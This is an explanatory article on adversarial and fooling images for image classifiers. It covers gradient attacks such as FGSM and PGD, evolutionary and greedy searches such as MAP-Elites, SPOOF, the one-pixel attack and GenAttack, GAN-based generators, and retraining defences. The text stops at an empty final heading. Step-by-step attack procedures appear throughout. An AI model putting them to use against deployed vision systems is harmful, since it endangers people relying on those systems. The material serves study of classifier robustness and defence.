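# Adversarial images made by evolutionary search and generative adversarial networks, and what they teach about defence

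## What is an adversarial image, and what can an attacker see?

An adversarial image is a picture made so that an image classifier labels it wrongly where a person would not. An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "horse" or "truck". The attacker usually starts with an ordinary photograph and adds a pattern too faint for a person to see, which changes the label. Adversarial images worry security engineers because classifiers help to steer cars and check faces. They also puzzle neural network researchers, because a program that labels thousands of horses correctly but fails on one of them after an invisible change may not have learned what its test scores suggest.

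An attacker who knows the classifier's internal weights can calculate which change to an image does the most damage. Without the weights, an attacker can find a damaging image by trial and selection, a method known as evolutionary search. An attacker can also train another network to generate damaging patterns on demand, usually as one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that learn by competing.

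### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave adversarial examples their name. They took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ return $l$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the legal range. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used the standard optimisation routine L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the classifier's error on the label $l$. They tuned the weight until the label changed. For every network and every image they tried, the routine found a change that people could hardly see. On AlexNet, a classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet, they altered randomly chosen pictures so that the network labelled them "ostrich".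 The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

Random noise is much less effective than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits barely readable, yet about half of them still got the right label. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the adversarial images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. Digits made against a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused errors in 20.3% of cases on a smaller network with layers of 100 units, and the rate in the other direction was 6.6%. Random noise larger than the adversarial changes caused no errors on either network.

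*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) then showed that a single calculation could replace the slow optimisation. Research has continued since, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example in much the same terms as the 2013 paper, which it credits with the first observation of one.

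### A classifier as a function

A computer represents a colour picture as a list of numbers. The examples below mostly use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so the values run from 0 to 1.

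A classifier is a function from that list to a set of probabilities, one per class, that add up to one. The label is the class with the highest probability. If $p_j(x)$ is the probability for class $j$ and $y$ is the true class, an attack with perturbation $\delta$ succeeds when

$$\arg\max_j \, p_j(x+\delta) \neq y$$

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on an image. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, $L(x,y) = -\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the true class $y$ for image $x$. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss over many images, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

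An attacker can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written $\nabla_x L$, to work out how to change the image so that the loss rises. The gradient is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each value in the image, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases. Backpropagation, the same procedure used to train the network, computes the whole list in one backward pass.

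In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss for the true class, and any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for that label. The distinction matters most when there are many classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, found untargeted errors on ImageNet uninteresting, since confusing one breed of sled dog with another counts as a success. They therefore targeted the class the network rated least likely for each picture, so that a dog might be labelled an airplane.

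### How large a change counts as small

Without some limit on the perturbation, the attacker could replace a horse with a truck. Researchers set the limit, or budget, with a norm, a rule that turns the whole list of changes into one number. They write the budget as ε (epsilon). Three norms cover nearly all the work on images:

- L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.
- L2 is ordinary distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
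- L0 is the number of values (or, in some papers, pixels) that change at all, by whatever amount.

The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets each value change by at most about 0.0314, or eight steps on the scale of 0 to 255. If all 3,072 values change by the full amount, the L2 size of the change is 0.0314 × √3072, or about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white has almost the same L2 size, √3 or about 1.73, but it leaves a white dot, while the first change is close to invisible. The norms therefore permit quite different pictures, and a budget in one norm is a poor guide to a budget in another. The same L-infinity budget also allows a larger L2 change in a larger image. For an ImageNet picture cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, 8/255 allows an L2 change of about 12.2.

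Goodfellow and colleagues justified the L-infinity norm by the precision of image files. A file with 8 bits per value discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a sensible classifier has no reason to react to one. An attacker who may change every value by more than half the full range can turn any picture uniform grey. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this point when criticising an earlier paper for reporting 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Between these extremes, the choice of budget is partly convention. A norm is a rough stand-in for human perception. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 change that nobody would notice.

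### Four kinds of access

What an attacker can do depends on what the target model reveals. Suppose the target is a service that labels photographs and the attacker has a picture of a horse.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient for any image. In a score-based attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights but can submit images and see the probabilities the model returns, such as 0.83 for horse and 0.09 for deer. If a small change to the image lowers 0.83 to 0.81, the attacker learns that the change helped. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class, "horse", which stays the same until the image crosses into another class, so most small changes yield no information. Each image the attacker submits in the last two settings is called a query.

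A transfer attack needs no trial queries. The attacker builds the image on a surrogate model that they hold and can take gradients from, then submits it to the target, hoping it works there too. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, consider these attacks the greatest threat to deployed systems because the attacker never has to interact with the target beforehand. Researchers often call score-based, decision-based and transfer attacks "black-box", although they differ greatly in what the attacker knows.

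Researchers usually assume that an attacker can give the classifier exact pixel values. Kurakin and colleagues tested this assumption by printing adversarial images on an office printer, photographing the pages with a phone and classifying the photographs. The classifier still mislabelled a large fraction of them, even though the attack did not account for the camera.

### The gradient attacks that serve as a yardstick

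With the gradient in hand, the attacker's problem is nearly arithmetic. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all values, of the gradient at that value times the change to it. Under an L-infinity budget the attacker may move every value by up to ε, so the best choice is to move each one by the full ε in the direction that its gradient favours. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

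$$x_{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

Each change is tiny, but there are 3,072 of them and their effects add up. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the best-known case, a photograph of a panda that a classifier labels as a gibbon after this one step. Goodfellow and colleagues had changed each value by no more than the smallest difference that an 8-bit file can record. On MNIST they allowed a much larger budget of 0.25, which still leaves the digits legible. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

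FGSM trusts the gradient at the starting image, and the gradient changes as the image moves. The iterated form takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t,y)\right)\right)$$

Here Π clips each value so that it stays within ε of the original image and inside the legal range. Kurakin and colleagues used this form with steps of 1 on the scale of 0 to 255. For a targeted attack, they replaced $y$ with the chosen label and subtracted the step instead of adding it. Mądry and colleagues called the method projected gradient descent (PGD) and started it from a random point inside the budget. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.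 The conjecture has experimental support but no proof, yet PGD became the usual benchmark for other attacks.

### Measuring an attack

The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. Wang and colleagues used ResNet-50 to build adversarial versions of 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Against ResNet-50 itself, the one-step attack succeeded on 49.2% of images and the ten-step attack on 99.6%. Against a different network, VGG-16, the one-step attack did better, succeeding on 54.6% of images compared with 36.5% for the ten-step attack. Researchers therefore need to report the attacker's kind of access along with the success rate, because the more successful attack in the white-box setting may transfer less well to other models. Some also attack only images that the classifier labels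 correctly to begin with, because otherwise its ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks.

Defenders measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training, and tested it at a budget of 8/255. It labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Accuracy was 64.2% on PGD images transferred from a separately trained copy of the network. Because accuracy varied this much for the same network, a robust accuracy means little without the name of the attack. It is also only an upper limit on accuracy within that budget, because a stronger attack could lower it.

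The third measure is the number of queries, and it applies to attackers who must learn from the target's answers. Queries take time and money, and a long run of nearly identical images may attract attention.

### Why search, and why train a generator

An attacker who sees only scores could estimate the gradient by nudging one value at a time and recording how the probabilities change. Each step would take 3,073 queries for a CIFAR-10 image, one for the original and one for each value, and about 150,000 for a cropped ImageNet picture. If the attacker sees only labels, this method fails because almost every nudge leaves the label unchanged. Testing every permitted image is also impractical. With changes limited to 8/255, each value has up to 17 permitted settings, which allows roughly 10^3780 different versions of a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker needs a method that learns from a modest number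 of trials and does not require derivatives.

Evolutionary search can produce adversarial images without using gradients. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the general loop in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*. The attacker starts with a population of candidates, for instance a few hundred random perturbations of one photograph. A fitness function might score each candidate by taking the classifier's loss on the altered picture and subtracting a penalty for the size of the change. Selection picks the fitter candidates as parents. Recombination mixes values from two or more parents into a child, and mutation randomly alters some of the child's values. The algorithm then scores the children, keeps the best of the parents and children as the next population, and repeats until a candidate changes the label or the queries run out. The attacker can compute fitness from the classifier's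 probabilities or, with some ingenuity, from its labels.

The drawback is that the work starts again with every image. *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) treated each image as a separate problem and gave its algorithms 500 candidates for up to 500 rounds, or at most 250,000 queries per run. Ten thousand images at that limit would need 2.5 billion queries. PGD needs far less computation, but it also repeats its 10 or 20 gradient calculations for each new image.

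A GAN offers a way to pay most of the cost once. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced it as a means of producing realistic images, and the word "adversarial" in the name refers to a contest between two networks; an ordinary GAN attacks no classifier. The generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real collection. They compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. In symbols the game is

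$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator accepts real images, and the second is high when it rejects generated ones. The discriminator is trained to raise the total and the generator to lower it, so *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes a maximisation in an inner loop and a minimisation in an outer one. In practice the two networks take turns, with one or a few steps for the discriminator and then one for the generator. The discriminator rejects the generator's crude early images so easily that the second term becomes nearly flat, leaving the generator almost no gradient to learn from, so Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues had the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead. In theory the game ends when generated images match the real ones so well that the discriminator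 outputs one half for every image.

An attacker can adapt a generative adversarial network by also training its generator to increase a classifier's error. The generator usually outputs a perturbation for a given photograph. Training is slow and needs gradients from the target or a surrogate. After that, each new photograph takes one forward pass through the generator, with no search or further gradients. The training isn't worthwhile for a single picture, but it becomes so when the attacker has thousands to alter or must alter them as fast as they arrive.

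## Can evolution produce meaningless images that a classifier is sure about?

An attacker can start an evolutionary search from random noise instead of a photograph, keeping whatever raises the probability that a classifier gives to some class. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried this in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, hoping to evolve recognisable images of starfish and baseballs. Most of the results were fooling images, which a classifier labels with high confidence although people see nothing meaningful in them.

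### One champion per class

Their main target was AlexNet, with its 1,000 ImageNet classes. A conventional evolutionary algorithm would need a separate run for each class. Nguyen and colleagues instead used MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in its general form. The user divides the possible solutions into cells, and the algorithm stores the best solution it has found for each cell. A robot designer might have one cell for each combination of height and weight, and store the fastest robot in each. For fooling images, each class is a cell, and the search runs as follows:

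1. Generate random images and store, for each class, the one with the highest probability.
2. Pick a stored champion at random and mutate a copy of it.
3. Submit the copy to the classifier, which returns 1,000 probabilities.
4. In every class where the copy beats the current champion, replace the champion with the copy.
5. Go back to step 2.

One query therefore tests an image against all 1,000 classes, and a mutant of one lizard's champion may become the champion for a different lizard. Mouret and Clune argue that such switches help the search past dead ends. The search can produce fooling images without them, though, since Nguyen and colleagues got the same result when they evolved images for one class at a time.

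### Two ways to store an image

The direct encoding stores a picture as a list of its pixel values. A 256 × 256 ImageNet picture takes 196,608 numbers, three per pixel, and all of them start as random noise. At first each number has a 10% chance of changing in a mutation, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations.

The indirect encoding stores each image as a small network, called a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), that takes the position $(x, y)$ of a pixel and returns its colour. Running the network for every position produces the image. Its nodes apply simple functions such as a sine or a Gaussian. A Gaussian of $x$ is symmetric about its centre, so it can make the left half of the image mirror the right, while a sine of $y$ can repeat a pattern from top to bottom. Evolution alters the network's weights, functions and connections, so a single mutation can change every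 pixel.

CPPNs can produce pictures that people recognise. Visitors to the website PicBreeder bred such pictures by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet's top label often matched the name the visitor gave. So if evolution guided by AlexNet's scores failed to produce recognisable pictures, the encoding alone could not explain the failure.

### What AlexNet accepted

On MNIST, both encodings reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. On ImageNet, the direct encoding reached a median confidence of only 21.59% across the classes after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes reached 99%. The CPPN images reached a median of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations. AlexNet's median confidence on real photographs was 86.7% when it labelled them correctly and 33.7% when it did not, so discarding low-confidence answers would not have removed a typical CPPN image.

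Many of the CPPN images contain features of the class the network assigns them. The "baseball" has red stitching on white and the "starfish" has orange on blue, often repeated many times. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the repeats, the network's confidence often fell a little. Some of these features also fooled other networks. A second copy of AlexNet, trained from a different random start, gave about 64% of the images the same label as the first copy, though only about 6% of the images received 99% confidence or more from both.

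Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to imitate. ImageNet has many breeds, and an image that scores high for one spaniel breed tends to score high for the others, which keeps any single probability down. Nguyen and colleagues also suggested that AlexNet may have overfitted dogs and cats less because it saw more of them in training. Their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

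### The replication on newer networks

In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both kinds of evolution on AlexNet and extended them to two later classifiers. ResNet-50, like AlexNet, is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into squares of 16 × 16 pixels and relates each square to all the others. They ran each attack at its original budget and again at 50,000 queries per class. The table gives the median confidence, followed by the share of the 1,000 classes that the attack fooled.

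| Attack | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original budget | 2,000 | 90.81% / 93.44% | 51.62% / 87.00% | 79.48% / 93.94% |
| CPPN, extended | 50,000 | 99.15% / 98.72% | 81.82% / 97.12% | 92.41% / 99.68% |
| Direct, original budget | 8,000 | 25.89% / 65.40% | 28.67% / 81.34% | 95.08% / 100% |
| Direct, extended | 50,000 | 99.91% / 99.14% | 79.51% / 96.44% | 99.49% / 100% |

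The AlexNet results at the original budgets are close to those of 2014. With about six times as many queries and a larger population, the direct encoding went from 25.89% to 99.91%, so its poor result in 2014 was probably due more to the budget than to any resistance in AlexNet. The success rates can include classes where the classifier was far from sure. For example, direct evolution at the original budget fooled ResNet-50 on 81.34% of classes, but with a median confidence of 28.67%.

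ViT-B/16 was the easiest to fool with noise. Direct evolution raised its confidence to 95.08% on a budget that left the other two networks below 30%. AlexNet, however, was more confident than ViT-B/16 on the CPPN patterns at both budgets. Gupta and colleagues suggest that there are many noise-like images that the transformer labels with high confidence, but this restates the finding more than it explains it. They compared one transformer with two convolutional networks that also differ from it in size and training, and none of their experiments isolated the cause.

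### How few pixels are enough

A classifier that responds to red stitching is at least responding to something baseballs have. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020), in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, wanted images without even that much, so they took a canvas of a single colour and altered a handful of pixels. For simple classifiers they proved when this works. Consider a linear classifier that chooses between two classes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Let $d_i$ be the weight of pixel $i$ for the first class minus its weight for the second. If these differences add up to zero or less, the best canvas is black, and changing $k$ pixels can bring the first class to confidence $M$ exactly when

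$$\ln\frac{M}{1-M} \le \text{the sum of the } k \text{ largest positive } d_i$$

If the weights add up to more than zero, the attacker starts from white and blackens pixels instead. A confidence of 90% needs a sum of about 2.2, and 99% needs about 4.6, which a few pixels with large weights can supply.

For deep networks, Kumano and colleagues chose the positions and colours of the altered pixels by differential evolution, which builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. On CIFAR-10, altering five pixels on a black canvas was enough to get about 99% confidence from VGG16 for any of the ten classes. The canvas colour mattered a great deal. On a blue canvas, confidence in the "car" class stayed at 0% even with 125 altered pixels, perhaps because the search was too weak to find a solution. On ImageNet, nearly all of their five-pixel images failed against ResNet-50. With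 ten pixels, they obtained one image that ResNet-50 classified as a centipede at 91% confidence, using 1,000 candidates and 30,000 rounds, or about 30 million evaluations.

SPOOF, the method that Gupta and colleagues introduced alongside their replication, drops the limit on the number of pixels and also drops the population. It is a score-based attack that improves one image at a time:

1. Take a classifier $f$, a target class $c$ and a query budget $T$, which is 50,000 on ImageNet.
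2. Set the image $x$ to all zeros, a black canvas, and set a counter of changes to zero.
3. Pick a pixel at random, and one of its three colour channels.
4. Draw a new value for that channel, uniformly between 0 and 1.
5. Make a copy $x'$ of the image with the new value in place.
6. If $f(x')_c > f(x)_c$, meaning the copy has a higher probability for the target class, replace $x$ with $x'$ and add one to the counter. Otherwise discard the copy.
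7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until the budget runs out, then return the image and the count.

SPOOF reached a median confidence of 96.85% on AlexNet by changing 2.35% of the pixels, 98.02% on ResNet-50 by changing 1.25%, and 99.61% on ViT-B/16 by changing 3.62%. To a person, the images look like black squares with scattered coloured dots. Some classes scored lower, which brought the mean confidence on AlexNet down to 75.42%. On ViT-B/16, the median passed 95% after about 13,700 queries.

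Gupta and colleagues describe SPOOF as far more efficient than the evolutionary attacks, and it does take much less computing time. On AlexNet it took 0.20 hours, against 1.92 for extended direct evolution and 73.80 for extended CPPN evolution, because it has no population to manage and no CPPNs to run. However, all three used 50,000 queries per class, so an attacker charged per query would save no money at that number of queries.

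### Retraining with fooling images as an extra class

The obvious countermeasure is to train the classifier to recognise fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against a network, added them to the training data under a new label, trained a second network, and then attacked that one. On MNIST this barely helped. They repeated the cycle up to a fifteenth network, when a quarter of the training images were fooling images, and the evolved images still received a median confidence of 99.15%.

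The same retraining worked much better on ImageNet. Adding 9,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class cut the network's median confidence on new CPPN images from 88.1% to 11.7%, while its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 PicBreeder pictures in the new class, although it had not been trained on any pictures like them. It seems to have learned to detect the CPPN style, which is easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

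Gupta and colleagues added 12,000 fooling images, 10,000 of them for training, then retrained the classifier and attacked it again. The table shows the median confidence before and after.

| Attack | Queries per class, before and after | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | 2,000 and 2,000 | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Direct | 50,000 and 50,000 | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
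| SPOOF | 50,000 and 150,000 | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

In the table, retraining worked only for ResNet-50 against direct evolution, where median confidence fell to 2.60%, though the attack still succeeded for 35.40% of the classes. SPOOF reached 99.72% on the retrained ResNet-50, up from 98.02% on the original, but with 150,000 queries instead of 50,000. Gupta and colleagues extended the budget because confidence was still climbing at 50,000 queries. They report no run of 150,000 on the original networks, so the rise can't show that retraining made matters worse. It does show that retraining did not stop an attacker who could make 150,000 queries.

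They conclude that retraining gives no meaningful protection, which goes further than the experiment allows. They retrained only the last layer of each network, so the network went on extracting the same features from every image. Nguyen and colleagues spent about ten days training their second ImageNet network, which may be why its confidence in their CPPN images fell so much more. Kumano and colleagues' results show a more basic problem with giving fooling images their own class, which is that an attacker can make kinds that were not in the training set. Their retrained network caught the sparse images in its test set, but it missed most of those on a canvas of a different colour, and a fresh search found new images that fooled it.

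### Far from any photograph

Unlike the adversarial images of the previous section, fooling images have no original, so there is no perturbation to measure or limit. They also have no correct label. An ImageNet classifier must divide its probability among 1,000 classes, with no option for "none of these", so the sensible output for a black square with dots would be roughly 0.1% per class. The classifier's error is its high confidence, which matters wherever a system treats a high probability as proof that an object or a face is present. Fooling images are not evidence that the classifier mislabels photographs, and a network that gave low confidence to every fooling image could still change its answer after an invisible change to a real picture.

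Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *SPOOK*, tested how fragile such images are, using nearly the same greedy search against image encoders. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and search engines compare these lists to match pictures with captions or other pictures. They attacked versions of CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, and DINOv3, which learned from pictures alone. The search started from a white canvas and changed about 0.3% of the colour values. In 94.1% of cases, CLIP matched the resulting image to the intended ImageNet caption ahead of 999 others. On average, these images matched the caption more closely than real photographs of the class did. Scattering the same number of dots at random succeeded 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

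The images rarely fooled other models. Those made for CLIP succeeded on DINOv3 0.6% of the time, and on a CLIP model that differed mainly in the size of its image squares 1.1% of the time. In a test on 64 targets, saving the images as JPEG files cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1% for those made for CLIP, and from 82.8% to zero for those made for DINOv3. However, Kumano and colleagues reported that their sparse images did transfer between networks. The risk is therefore greatest for a service that runs one known encoder on exactly the file a user uploads. Recompressing uploads would spoil most of these images, unless an attacker applied the same compression to each candidate before scoring it.

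## How do genetic algorithms and differential evolution alter a real photograph?

When evolutionary search starts from a real photograph instead of noise, the changes it can make are limited. The one-pixel attack restricts how many pixels change, but each can change by any amount. GenAttack, a genetic algorithm, can change every value in the image, but only slightly.

### One pixel, five numbers

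*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) lets the attacker change only one pixel. Each candidate is five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The attack is score-based. When the attacker wants a particular wrong label, a candidate's fitness is the probability the classifier gives that label after the change.

Su and colleagues improved the candidates by differential evolution. For each candidate $x_i$, the algorithm picks three others at random and combines them into a child:

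$$\text{child}_i = x_{r1} + F\,(x_{r2} - x_{r3})$$

The scale $F$ is 0.5, so the child is one candidate plus half the difference between two others. (The paper prints a plus sign inside the bracket, presumably by mistake, since the formula is described there as the usual one, which has a minus sign.) The child then competes only with $x_i$, and the fitter of the two survives.

Suppose the photograph shows a cat and the attacker wants the classifier to label it "dog". The table shows one generation with four candidates and invented probabilities.

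| | Candidate (column, row, red, green, blue) | P(dog) | Child's recipe | Child | P(dog) | Survivor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12, 20, 200, 40, 90 | 0.08 | 2 + ½(3 − 4) | 12, 18, 255, 10, 30 | 0.31 | child |
| 2 | 10, 16, 220, 30, 60 | 0.15 | 3 + ½(1 − 4) | 17, 17, 255, 60, 35 | 0.06 | parent |
| 3 | 18, 10, 250, 120, 40 | 0.03 | 1 + ½(4 − 2) | 14, 15, 135, 105, 110 | 0.05 | child |
| 4 | 14, 6, 90, 160, 100 | 0.02 | 2 + ½(1 − 3) | 7, 21, 195, 0, 85 | 0.01 | parent |

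For the first child, candidate 3 minus candidate 4 is (4, 4, 160, −40, −60). Half of that is (2, 2, 80, −20, −30), and adding it to candidate 2 gives (12, 18, 300, 10, 30). No pixel can have a red value of 300, so the example cuts it to 255. The best probability rises from 0.15 to 0.31 in one generation. The third child survives with a probability of only 0.05 because it only had to beat its own parent, which is how differential evolution keeps weak but different candidates in the population. The step size also adjusts automatically, because the differences between candidates are large while they are scattered and shrink as they gather around one good pixel.

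Su and colleagues used 400 candidates and at most 100 generations. They drew the starting positions evenly across the picture and the starting colours from a normal distribution centred on 128, the middle of the range. The targeted search stopped early once the target class's probability passed 50%.

### How often one pixel is enough

Su and colleagues attacked three CIFAR-10 networks on two versions of the test images. The version from the competition site Kaggle includes rotated, blurred and otherwise damaged pictures, and they attacked its pictures whether or not the network had labelled them correctly. On the original test set, they attacked only pictures the network had labelled correctly. The table gives the attack success rates.

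| Network | Kaggle, any wrong label | Kaggle, chosen label | Original, any wrong label | Original, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 19.82% | 22.60% | 3.56% |
| Network in network | 72.85% | 23.15% | 35.20% | 4.93% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 17.09% | 31.40% | 6.00% |

The original test set is a fairer trial than the Kaggle set, whose figures people usually quote. One pixel changed the label of roughly a fifth to a third of the original test images. The targeted figures for that set come from a smaller search, with 300 candidates and 50 generations, which may explain some of the drop from the Kaggle figures. A follow-up, *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), uses the same search settings and also counts only images that the network first labelled correctly. It adds that a network may resist ordinary perturbations but fall to a single pixel, or the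 reverse.

Published figures for the attack also differ because the paper changed between versions. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, repeats an early claim of 70.97% success with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong labels. The later version gives 68.36% success and 73.22% average confidence for the Kaggle images.

Su and colleagues attacked AlexNet with 150 ImageNet pictures. They lowered the probability of the true class instead of raising that of a chosen class, and succeeded on 16.04% of the pictures. The average confidence in the wrong label was only 22.91%, as one would expect from a search that pushes one class down without pushing any other up. They used the same number of candidates and generations as on CIFAR-10, although a 227 × 227 picture has about 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might well have done better.

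The pixel usually changes a great deal, by an average of 123 to 158 per colour channel on the scale of 0 to 255, and a bright dot on a 32 × 32 picture is often easy to see. The attack also takes many queries, between 12,400 and 20,000 per adversarial image on the CIFAR-10 networks and 25,600 on AlexNet. For the Kaggle figures on any wrong label, Su and colleagues ran nine targeted searches per picture and counted a success if any of them worked, which took more queries than a single search.

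Some labels are much easier to reach than others. Changing one pixel often caused a cat to be classified as a dog, but hardly ever as a car. On the original test set, ships were often misclassified as airplanes, but the reverse was rare. A few pictures could be given any of the nine wrong labels by changing a different pixel for each.

An attack that alters a few more pixels can succeed more often and make fainter changes. With three pixels, the success rate on the all-convolutional network rose from 68.71% to 86.53% on the Kaggle images. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018) altered five pixels and added a distortion control to the fitness function, which reduced the average change to 19.39 per channel.

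### GenAttack changes every pixel a little

A five-number candidate suits differential evolution, but a perturbation of the whole picture has 3,072 numbers on CIFAR-10 and 268,203 on a 299 × 299 ImageNet picture. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, searched that larger space with a genetic algorithm, under an L-infinity budget and always towards a chosen label. The attack runs as follows:

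1. Make six copies of the photograph and add random noise, within the budget, to every value of each.
2. Submit the copies to the classifier and compute their fitness.
3. If the fittest copy already has the target label, stop.
4. Carry the fittest copy into the next generation unchanged.
5. Fill each of the other five places with a child. Draw two parents, favouring the fitter copies, take each value from one parent or the other, add noise to a few values, and clip the result to the budget.
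6. Return to step 2.

The fitness for target class $t$ compares its probability with that of all the other classes together:

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \log f_t(x) - \log \sum_{c \neq t} f_c(x)$$

A copy that the classifier assigns to the target class with a probability of 0.10 has a fitness of log(0.10/0.90), or −2.20. At 0.02, the fitness is −3.89. The selection probabilities come from a softmax, which divides each fitness by a temperature $\tau$, raises $e$ to the power of the result, and scales the values to add up to one. With $\tau = 1$, the first copy is 5.4 times as likely as the second to become a parent. A lower temperature would increase this ratio.

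In crossover, the child takes each value from the first parent with probability

$$p = \frac{\text{fitness}_1}{\text{fitness}_1 + \text{fitness}_2}$$

and otherwise from the second. The formula as printed has an odd consequence. Fitness is negative whenever the target's probability is below one half, which is most of the search. For the two copies above, $p$ is 2.20/6.09, or 0.36, so the child takes most of its values from the weaker parent. Selection still favours the fitter copies, and the best one always survives, which may be why the attack works anyway.

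Mutation adds noise with a probability of 5% in the CIFAR-10 experiments, and the noise can be as large as the whole perturbation budget. A population of six is very small for a genetic algorithm. A larger one needs fewer generations, but every member requires a query, and in a trial on 20 images Alzantot and colleagues found six to be a reasonable compromise.

They made two changes for ImageNet. The attack evolves a coarse pattern and stretches it to the size of the photograph, so one evolved number shifts a patch of neighbouring pixels. Alzantot and colleagues set the reduced size to 96; for a grid of 96 × 96 with three colours, that leaves 27,648 numbers to search instead of 268,203. The attack also lowers its mutation settings when progress stalls. If the best fitness fails to improve for 100 generations, a counter $n$ goes up by one, and the mutation probability $\rho$ and the range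 of the noise $\alpha$ (as a share of the budget) become

$$\rho = \max(0.1,\; 0.5 \times 0.9^{n}), \qquad \alpha = \max(0.15,\; 0.4 \times 0.9^{n})$$

The search therefore starts with large, frequent changes and ends with smaller, less frequent ones. The range stops shrinking after 10 stalls and the probability after 16. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, the two changes to the search together cut the median number of queries from 97,493 to 11,081. Every attack succeeded in both versions.

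Alzantot and colleagues compared GenAttack with ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient from small differences in the scores. On CIFAR-10, GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of images with a median of 804 queries, while ZOO succeeded on 93.3% with about 2.06 million. ZOO is a weak baseline for query counts, though, because it estimates gradients one value at a time, which is about the least efficient way to do it. On Inception-v3, a more efficient gradient estimator from the same year needed 14,737 queries. GenAttack needed 25% fewer, a much smaller advantage than it had over ZOO.

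### GenAttack against defended models

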